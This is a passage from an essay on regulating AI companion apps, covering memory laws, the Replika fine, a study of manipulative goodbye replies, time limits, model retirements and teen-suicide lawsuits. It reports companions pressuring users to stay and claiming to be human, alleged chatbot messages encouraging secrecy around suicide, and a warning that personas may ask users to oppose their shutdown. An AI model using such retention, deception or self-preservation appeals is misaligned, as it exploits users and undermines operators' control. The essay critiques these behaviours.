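Guo and colleagues turned this into a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each remembered fact, the model checks whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, why now is the right moment to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the fact, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. If the model asks, its question should not reveal the fact. "Would it help to bring in something you told me before?" is safer than "Shall we talk about the miscarriage?" when someone else can see the screen.

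The Reconsider instructions were tested on five models and 80 invented scenarios, with two other models as judges. One judge preferred the Reconsider reply in 37% of 400 comparisons and the ordinary reply in 21%. The other preferred the Reconsider reply in 51% and the ordinary reply in 28%. The rest were ties. The gains were clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini and uncertain for GPT and Claude. Each judge also tended to score models from its own maker higher, and no companion users rated the replies.

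The instructions could also make a model too cautious. One invented user, who had been worrying about a delayed project and a lease, wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake. In its ordinary reply, the model asked which of the two it was. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess, so the user had to explain everything again.

### What each law limits

New York's S9051B limits how long a companion may use what a minor has told it. From 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text, a companion may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it acquired that information from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The act restricts use but not storage, and it doesn't provide for a setting that lets a parent switch memory back on. It defines neither "session" nor "matters personal", so an operator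 can't be sure whether a tutoring chatbot may remember that a student finds fractions hard.

If Mara skips the age check, the limit covers her too, and Theo can't ask on Friday about the dinner she mentioned on Thursday.

Adam's Law requires persistent memory to be off by default for children from July 2027, and only a parent can turn it on for a child under 16. The text published by CalMatters defines this memory as the use of earlier conversations in later ones. It exempts information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply the user's preferences or maintain device settings.

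For users aged 16 and over, reopening a saved chat doesn't count as persistent memory if the operator doesn't use saved chats to build a lasting profile. This provision mentions only that age group, so reopening a chat probably does count as persistent memory for a 15-year-old. An operator may also provide memory by default to users aged 16 and over if it has effective controls against the weakening of its safety measures. These controls could stop memory from reviving or extending earlier conversations on risky subjects, or limit long exchanges.

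China does not limit how long a companion may use a memory in conversation. Under Article 16 of the Interim Measures, as translated by City-Yuwa, providers must secure interaction data, let users copy and delete it, and not give it to third parties without clear consent or a legal basis. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. Users can therefore permit this training, although IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* calls the rule a prohibition. In the law-firm commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect that companies may have to change the common practice of training on chats by default and letting users opt out.

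Article 8 of the Chinese rule also bars content that coaxes out private information. A companion could therefore break the rule by pressing a boy for details of a death to fill gaps in his profile, even before storing anything he said.

### A bereavement at eight in the morning

Suppose Ben, who is 15, writes at 8:00 that his grandfather died in the night. The table shows whether his companion may use this later, assuming each law is in force and the operator knows Ben's age.

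| Law and settings | 19:00, same session | 21:00, same session | New chat the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Yes, after 11 hours | No, after 13 hours | No, because it is a new session |
| Adam's Law, default settings | Does not arise, because the session ends by 9:00 | Does not arise | Only if needed for his safety |
| Adam's Law, if a parent lifts only the time limits | Yes, in the same conversation | Yes | Only if needed for his safety |
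| Adam's Law, if a parent also turns on memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he has deleted it |

At 19:00 in New York, the companion could use what Ben had told it that morning to interpret "I can't concentrate on this essay." It couldn't open with "How are you coping without your grandad?", because the act also restricts unprompted questions about feelings. Two hours later, Ben writes, "I keep thinking about him." The twelve-hour limit has passed, so the companion must reply as though it doesn't know who "him" is. If it asks and Ben tells it again, it can presumably use his answer as new information for another twelve hours.

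To comply, the operator must remove the morning's messages and any summary of them from the model's input, even though Ben can still see the messages on his screen. He may find it cruel that the companion can no longer refer to them by bedtime. The rule limits how much a companion can retain about a child, but its twelve-hour limit seems poorly suited to grief.

California's rule has the opposite weakness. It restricts the use of "prior conversations", so a single chat that never ended could carry everything forward without counting as persistent memory. The one-hour session limit makes this unlikely by default, but a parent can lift it without realising that doing so also affects what the companion remembers.

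### When forgetting hides a warning

Suppose Ben tells his AI companion on Monday that he doesn't want to be alive. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks it for help with a note to go with the guitar he is giving to a friend. The request is harmless on its own, but after Monday's message it could be a warning sign. A companion with no record of that message will miss the sign and help him polish the note.

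Adam's Law excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory, so a companion could still ask a child on Thursday, "On Monday you said you didn't want to be alive. Is that still how you feel?" The word "necessary" should stop an operator from using the exemption to store every sad remark and make the companion sound more caring.

An earlier draft of the law would have made such a warning much easier to lose. It would have required operators to delete children's chats within 48 hours by default, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves based on the conversations.

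New York's S9051B has no safety exception to its limit on memory. Read literally, it prohibits the companion from using Monday's message on Thursday, even for safety. An operator has two arguments against that reading. First, the act restricts the companion's "design features", so a separate monitoring system that alerts trained staff might fall outside it. Second, the act leaves in place New York's 2025 companion law, which requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. A court could read the two laws together and allow the use of earlier messages where the protocol requires them. The second argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants, which the 2025 law may not cover.

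Operators shouldn't have to rely on either argument when a child may be in danger. The legislature could add an exception for preventing serious harm, or the attorney general could try to clarify the point by regulation. Until then, an operator could record the date and nature of each warning in a small safety file that the persona can't read. A separate system would use the file only to start the crisis protocol. This would keep Monday's message from becoming material for a more intimate conversation, though some legal risk might remain.

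### Intimate data and Italy's case against Replika

European data protection law can stop an operator from holding intimate data at all. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's operator, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had given users inadequate privacy information and that, when the order was made, the company had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing and had no age checks, even though it claimed to exclude children. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into the training of Replika's model.

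In April 2026, Duan and colleagues cited the fine as evidence of stricter European enforcement. Luka could challenge the decision in the Italian courts, so anyone relying on it as a precedent should check for an appeal or a later ruling.

The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone lonelier or more dependent, which makes data protection law easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Data protection law also protects adults. A companion's logs are likely to contain details of users' health and sex lives, and European law generally requires explicit consent or another specific justification for processing them. An operator that adds memory to an existing app should therefore not assume that users agreed to it when they accepted the original terms.

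### Controls a user can understand

One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. An operator can offer all of these controls on a single page that shows each memory, its date and whether the user said it or the software inferred it. A correction should replace the old entry, or Theo may keep treating Mara as unemployed after she has found a job.

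Memories should also expire at different rates. One interviewee said "one week is enough" for a passing mood. An allergy should stay in memory until the user removes it. Details about health, sex and other people's secrets could stay out of long-term memory unless the user chooses to save them. No memory should be used for advertising, whatever the user's age.

If Mara deletes a chat about her mother, its contents may survive in a summary, the search index, her profile and an archive. The operator should remove every copy, then test the result by raising the subject in a new chat. If the law requires the operator to keep a record, as California does after some self-harm warnings, the operator should say so plainly and prevent the persona from using the record.

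It makes sense for a parent to control a companion's memory settings for a young child, but a teenager also has a claim to privacy. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* objected to a draft rule that would have let a parent have a 16-year-old's entire chat history deleted. The final Chinese rules do not include it.

Users should be able to export their memories in a form that people and other apps can read. The file should include the operator's inferences, which the European right to move data between services usually doesn't cover. It will also contain things Ana told Mara in confidence, so the app should let Mara remove them before she gives the file to another company. Even if she never shares the file, having a copy would let her stop talking to Theo without losing what she wrote about her mother.

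## Letting people leave: goodbyes, time limits and shutdowns

Mara might stop talking to Theo for the night or cancel her subscription for good. She might also lose him if his operator closes the service or replaces his underlying model. Ending a chat for the night is the easiest of these exits to study, because many users say goodnight before they leave.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

People tell AI companions when they are leaving, which they rarely do with a shopping site. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found these goodbyes by searching three sets of chat records for 60 common phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". An operator could use an equally simple search to detect when a user is about to leave.

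They then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was a manipulative farewell, meaning one that is emotionally loaded and makes it harder to leave. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

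The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative. Coverage of an earlier version gave 43%. The current paper's discussion still refers to "nearly half", which its data no longer support.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted that the user would miss something (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few (3%) ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

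Because every conversation was new, the audit measured only how the apps treat new users. It can't show whether they put more pressure to stay on someone who has used them for two years, or whether anyone at the companies intended the pressure. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training or developers' instructions, or was not designed at all.

### What the replies do to people

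The researchers next tested five of the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye as instructed, and received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. They could then click a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

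| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
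| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The claim that manipulation increases engagement by "up to 14×" comes from the first two rows. It compares the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" hook and after a neutral farewell. Dividing 3.60 by 0.23 gives nearly 16, so the published figure seems to count only the increase. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the hook led people to send about three more short messages and stay 82 seconds longer.

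That is little for one evening, but an operator that judges its product by messages sent would see it as a great success. Many of those messages were attempts to leave. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply, they said again that they were leaving. Some were polite. One participant, after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

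Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. With every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which fits people writing a quick retort and leaving. These explanations rest on mediation analysis, so they are less certain than the finding that the AI's replies kept people talking.

Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, even when Jessie pleaded. But they had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes, whereas some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had spent months reassuring companions that claimed to need them. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. We can't infer much from such short chats about how people would respond to a companion they had loved for a year.

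The results on wanting to quit are the most worrying for anyone who expects the market to solve this problem. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, but the tactic that held them longest did not. They rated that tactic as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so they noticed it but apparently didn't mind enough to leave.

The experiments were also partly artificial. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have stayed for "one more thing" because they thought it was part of the task, which would exaggerate the effect of curiosity. None of the three samples consisted specifically of companion users. The paper reports 3,300 participants, but the samples add up to 3,458.

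### A clean goodbye

When Mara types "Right, bed. Night, Theo", a manipulative reply might be "Already? There's something about Ana I've been meaning to tell you." A clean one would be "Night, Mara. Hope the dentist's quick." The clean reply is warm and uses what Theo remembers, but it gives her nothing to answer and no reason to worry about him.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, includes a checklist covering cliffhangers, topics deliberately left open for next time, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and phrases such as "I'm always here for you". The test treats users who asked for a companion separately. That makes sense for warmth, but users who ask for a friend haven't asked for cliffhangers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a framework for teenagers' companions, includes an "Ease of Exit" principle, under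 which the companion shows no jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves.

An operator can build this with the same phrase search that makes manipulation easy. When the software detects a goodbye, it can check its next reply against the list and replace the reply if it fails. It should also hold back notifications, because a message like "Can't sleep, thinking about you" ten minutes later would undo even a good farewell.

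The rule needs two exceptions. If Mara has asked Theo to remind her about her tablets before bed, "Before you go, tablets" helps her. And if someone who has been in despair for weeks writes "Goodbye, and thank you for everything", the crisis protocol should take over.

The text of Adam's Law published by CalMatters prohibits discouraging a child from taking breaks. That rule covers "You're leaving already?" fairly clearly and "one more thing" less clearly. For adults, De Freitas and colleagues argue that these tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns and the EU AI Act's concern with manipulation. The EU argument is difficult to make because a regulator would have to find significant harm in a series of 82-second delays. Evidence that the delays make a particular group of users lose sleep would strengthen it.

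### Break reminders and time limits

Some people talk for hours without saying goodbye, and the law has begun to interrupt them.

| Rule | Who it covers | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Everyone | Reminder to take a break | After two hours of continuous use |
| California's SB 243, probably until January 2027 | Known minors | Reminder to take a break and that the companion is AI | At least every three hours of continuing interaction |
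| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children, and anyone whose age the operator has not determined | The session ends, and chat ends for the day | After one hour a session and two hours a day |

Only a parent can change the limits in Adam's Law, and nobody can change them if no parent's account is linked.

The reminders depend on the length of a single session, while Adam's Law limits total time per day. Suppose Ben, who is 15, chats with his companion four times in a day, for 50 minutes each time. Neither reminder would appear during those 200 minutes, because no session lasted two hours. Under Adam's Law, he would have to stop 20 minutes into the third session. He could then open another company's app, since the daily limit covers only companions that one operator controls. The law also sets no minimum gap between sessions, so he could use both hours almost without a pause.

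There is little direct evidence on whether reminders work for AI companions, but gambling offers a rough comparison. In 2015, Auer and Griffiths reported on a gambling website that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A plain message led 0.67% of them to stop. A fuller one, which mentioned how few people play for that long and suggested a break, led 1.39% to stop, about twice as many, though nearly everyone still kept playing. Gamblers who have played 1,000 games may be unusually hard to interrupt, but the same may be true of people who have talked to a companion for two hours.

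Hard limits have a longer history in Chinese gaming. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, allowed only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. In a 2023 analysis of about seven billion hours of play, Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that the 2019 rule had made heavy gaming less common. Their data covered one part of the industry and did not identify which players were children, so heavy play by adults could have hidden a fall among children. The data also predate the 2021 rule.

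The comparison is most useful for understanding evasion. China can check a player's identity against a national system, but Just Security reports that children get around such checks on companion apps by registering with an adult's identity or phone number. American operators have no such national system. Companions are also easier to replace than a particular game, because a child who reaches a time limit can confide in whatever assistant is on the family computer.

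The comparison with video games holds less well for the harm an interruption can do. A game can usually save a player's progress, but a boy who is cut off while describing what happened at school may not start again. The limit in Adam's Law has no stated exception for a conversation in progress. An operator should therefore start its crisis protocol for a child in danger before the session closes, and begin winding down about ten minutes early for everyone else. The app, not the persona, should announce the end, because a persona saying "They're making me go, I hate this" would be another manipulative farewell.

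Even a limit that reduced use might not make anyone less lonely. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, heavier users gained no more from giving up AI than lighter users did, so cutting use from four hours to two may matter less than what people do with the freed time. Protecting sleep and homework is a good enough reason to limit children's use. Adults would do better with limits they choose, such as 45 minutes a night. Any increase would take effect only the next day, so that users couldn't extend a conversation by raising the limit during it.

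### Cancelling, deleting and taking a copy

General consumer law already governs much of how people leave AI companions. The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. California requires businesses to let people who subscribed online cancel online. European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and have it erased in many circumstances. Legislators wrote these rules for websites, which can make a cancel button hard to find, but a companion can also plead with the user to stay.

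Research that De Freitas and colleagues cite describes social media companies that obstructed people who wanted to leave by allowing account deletion only from a desktop browser, demanding confirmation by email, or keeping users' data indefinitely. Companions can add emotional pressure to these obstacles, so the persona should have no part in keeping a customer. If Mara tells her companion, Theo, that she is thinking of cancelling, he can say, "That's under Settings, then Subscription. You'd keep access until the 30th, and your chats stay until you delete them." He shouldn't ask why. The company may offer her a discount once, in its own name, on the cancellation page.

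The page should let her choose separately whether to stop paying, delete her data or get a copy of it, and should explain that removing the app from her phone may do none of these. Cancelling should take no more steps than subscribing did. The operator should state the date by which it will have deleted her data, and should send no messages in Theo's voice after she leaves.

Whether users should be able to restore a companion they have deleted is a harder question. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines Reddit posts about the end of relationships with companions. One user had left by following strict rules that included "no 'one last message'" and no replacement character. Giving everyone 30 days to restore a companion would help someone who deleted it in anger, but it would tempt this user every day. Operators could let users choose between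 immediate and delayed deletion, with neither selected in advance.

Adam's Law prohibits an operator from deleting a child's account while it is linked to conversations the operator must preserve because of a risk of self-harm. The operator could still switch off the companion and stop all contact. Families may not expect this exception, so the operator should explain to them why the account remains.

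### When the companion disappears

When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users said their companions seemed "cold" or "lobotomized", although the app still worked and the characters kept their names. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study in which users equated the change with their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. Later that year, another app, Soulmate, shut down. Some users held digital funerals, while others tried to recreate their companions elsewhere.

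GPT-4o drew a similar reaction, although OpenAI offered it as a general-purpose assistant. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

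OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had built the warmth people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The percentage is a poor measure of demand because, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI had brought the model back for paying users. One of the replacements, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

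Protesters using the hashtag #keep4o expressed more than grief. Lai analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% described an attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some described both. Many protesters objected that they had lost the right to choose. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% were demands for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, 12% for fair notice, help with moving or an adequate replacement, and only 1% for compensation or similar redress.

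These figures describe a campaign and can't show how many users were distressed. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts. So far, Wu has checked the model's sorting against a person's only for the reasons people gave, on a sample of 200, so the percentages for demands could change.

The Chinese persona closures of July 2026 affected more companions at once, with about ten days' notice. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao had removed its personas on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen followed on 15 July. Just Security describes users mourning personas they had spent years training to speak like someone they had lost. Others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation, while some parents of small children were relieved.

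ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang. This gave them an alternative, but because of a rule against inducing dependence, ByteDance was sending attached users to a product built around persona chat.

### Why some endings are harder to get over

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest why people react so differently to the same update. They gathered 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities, used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to concern endings, and read about 800 closely. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company and its software. When the replies changed, they concluded that the real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and tried to rescue it.

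People who believed they could reverse the loss tended to keep trying. One person kept feeding saved conversations into new systems, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find the most closure, even when leaving hurt.

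The last finding may partly reflect who chooses to leave, since a person who deletes a companion has probably begun to let go of it. Reddit also attracts people who want help or sympathy, so the data leave out those who switched to another app without much distress. Even so, the pattern suggests that reversing a shutdown under pressure has a drawback. Replika restored erotic roleplay in March 2023 for people who had joined before February, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. These decisions relieved users but also gave them reason to hope that the next loss would be temporary.

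### Closing a companion humanely

Suppose Theo's operator has decided to close on 30 June. The evidence supports roughly the following steps, though nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Before announcing anything, the operator estimates how many people use Theo daily, how many have described him as their main support, and whether a smaller change would do. It brings in someone who understands grief before the decision, when that person can still affect it.
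2. In late March it announces the date, gives the real reason and keeps to both. It stops selling new subscriptions the same day and promises refunds for unused months.
3. Until June, Theo stays as he is. If the operator swapped in a cheaper model in April, Mara would lose him twice, and the first time she wouldn't know whether the change was permanent.
4. Mara can download her conversations in a form she can read without the app. The description of Theo's character is a separate file, so that she can keep a record without being nudged into rebuilding him.
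5. If she asks Theo about the closure, he confirms the date and tells her where to save her chats. He doesn't say he is frightened, ask her to campaign for him or recommend the company's other app.
6. After 30 June a person answers messages from former users for some weeks, and the operator confirms when it has deleted their data.

The three months' notice is a judgement, because the studies describe reactions to almost no notice, ten days and fifteen days but don't compare them. The first, third and fourth steps develop suggestions by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who recommend assessing the impact of a closure, running old and new models side by side during a transition, and letting users export records in open formats. Exporting also carries a risk, because the user caught in a cycle of rescue attempts was working from an archive.

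Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose companions that are designed to end. In their mock-ups the companion is a cloud that will eventually disperse, and it suggests parting once the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite feeling anxious. For a shy student, the parting could feel more like finishing a course than a loss. But a lonely person might learn that reporting good news makes the companion leave, and a widow with no friends left would have no one to turn to afterwards. They acknowledge that some users have no human relationships to move towards, and they have not tested the designs.

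### Abrupt removal or continued dependence

Gradual closure keeps people using a product that may be harming them, so how much notice is justified depends on the harm. Suppose a companion with five million users contributes to one serious injury a month for every 100,000 of them (invented figures). Three months' notice would mean about 150 more injuries, which is too many to accept in order to soften other users' grief. If the concern is instead a slight average rise in loneliness, three more months would do little damage, and a sudden closure could easily do more.

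An operator can sometimes stop the dangerous behaviour at once and phase out the rest. It could block the companion from encouraging self-harm or pleading with users who say goodbye, while leaving its name, memory and humour alone. But even a partial change can cause grief. Replika users mourned companions that had lost one feature. Removing a feature that users consider central to the relationship needs nearly as much care as closing the service. If there is no time for that, the operator should at least explain the change plainly on the day and have people available to answer questions.

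Users' attachment to a companion doesn't justify ignoring every objection to its shutdown. Some would treat the protests as a reason for firmness, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The warning deserves attention, particularly if a persona has been asking users to save it. But if every protest counted in favor of the shutdown, no user could object without seeming to prove the company right. Someone who wants more time to copy two years of conversations is making a reasonable request, however attached they are.

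Abrupt removal also doesn't reliably end dependence. The people who rebuilt their companions on other services were still attached to them, and their new operators may have had weaker safeguards. Zhao and colleagues' participants benefited slightly from a break, but they had agreed to it and knew they could go back. Someone who loses a companion on ten days' notice hasn't agreed to it and can't go back. A better test of shutdowns would randomly assign users of a closing service to stop on one date or to reduce their use over several weeks, then ask them three months later how they were sleeping, whom they had seen and whether they had found a replacement.

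## Protecting children

An adult who relies too much on an AI companion can remember earlier friendships and notice what has changed. A ten-year-old has few friendships to look back on, and a fifteen-year-old's first romance may be with a chatbot. Stricter rules for children therefore make sense, but the difference between children and adults shrinks with age, and a seventeen-year-old may feel insulted by a rule that suits a nine-year-old.

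### Why age matters

Children learn to be friends partly through conflict. When a friend sulks and a child apologises, both discover that the friendship can survive. An AI companion that is always available and never needs a real apology gives the child no practice at this. Nobody has shown that companions stunt teenagers' social skills in general, because the long trials enrolled adults. But the possible loss is larger for children, who are still learning these skills, than for adults who learned them long ago.

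De Freitas notes that self-control also develops late, and some teenagers write about struggling with it. One described always choosing the chatbot over revision as exams approached, despite knowing exactly what the consequences would be.

Telling a child that the companion is software doesn't remove the problem. One young user felt guilty about liking someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life.

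### What teenagers write about their companions

These accounts come from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the 2026 study of teenagers' overreliance by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi of Drexel University. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used a keyword search to narrow these to 9,884. They then used a language model to estimate which posts 13-to-17-year-olds had written, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of teachers and parents. The model also extracted quotations, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original post exactly. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers sorted the groups into 53 topics.

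About 44% of the posts described problems such as guilt, stigma, trouble at school or loss of control over use. About 40% described the chatbot as a source of support that was always available, and many described both. In 20% of the posts, chatbots had pushed the conversation towards romantic, sexual or stereotyped roles. One user had set up a character as a parent, but it kept turning sexual. Another told a character they were underage, but it carried on.

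Some of the good experiences would be hard to replace. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. Another rehearsed a confession with the AI before telling a crush the truth.

The percentages can't show how common any of this is among teenagers. The keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or heavy use with attempts to stop, so it favored posts about problems. The researchers never verified anyone's age. More than a third of the quotations fitted no topic, and the two researchers sorted the topics together, so we don't know whether they would have agreed independently. The study is most useful as a list of failures to test for. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), found similar accounts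 of compulsive use and distress among teenagers on Character.AI, but it can't show how common these problems are either.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The fullest court account of her allegations is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the case could go ahead. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so nothing in the next two paragraphs is a finding.

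Garcia alleged that Sewell talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and that the conversations became romantic and sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women. He gave up basketball, spent more time alone in his room and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and thought social media was the cause.

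Garcia blamed a design that made the app's characters seem human. They stuttered, said "Uhm", showed the dots that mean someone is typing, and in many cases insisted they were real people. One presented itself as a licensed therapist. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up. Her original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), alleged that AI developers intentionally give their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to memory that builds a psychiatric profile of a child.

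In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A family could therefore sue over the typing dots or the lack of age checks, much as it could over a faulty car seat. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her for addressing the First Amendment only briefly, when courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

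In January 2026 Garcia and the companies agreed to settle, so no appeals court will resolve that disagreement in this case. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed to settle suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) found no settlement terms in the court filings. A settlement doesn't establish whether the app caused Sewell's death.

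### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, whose messages from ChatGPT about his brother were discussed earlier, was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. In their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework in September 2024 and within months was confiding his anxiety and then his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note.

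The Raines blame five features of GPT-4o: memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also blame two changes to the model's instructions. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with one requiring it to make users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. By the Raines' count, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

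OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

Both sides' accounts of the messages could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still encourage a boy to keep things from his mother. The boy's history makes it harder to show what ChatGPT changed, but California's courts generally ask whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were others. The complete chat logs, read in order, would be much better evidence than either side's count.

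The Raines' case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits over ChatGPT, including theirs, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court will handle their common questions together before any trial. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

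In eight suits filed the same day as Mathias's, states also allege that OpenAI gave parents false assurance, partly through app ratings of 12+ and 13+, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate checks on whether users were children.

Rules for protecting children should account for the difference between the two products. Sewell used an app built for talking to characters, while Adam used a homework tool. A law that kept under-18s off companion apps might have kept Sewell off Character.AI, but it would not have affected Adam unless its definition of companion apps covered general-purpose assistants.

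### Keep children out, change the product, or leave it to parents

| Rule or policy | What under-18s get | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, since November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Nobody |
| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Chat without twelve kinds of feature | Nobody |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Chat with limits on time, memory and intimacy | A parent, for time and memory |
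| China's Interim Measures | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian must consent for under-14s | Nobody, for partners and relatives |
| Australia's industry codes, since March 2026 | No access to sexual or self-harm material from companions | Nobody |
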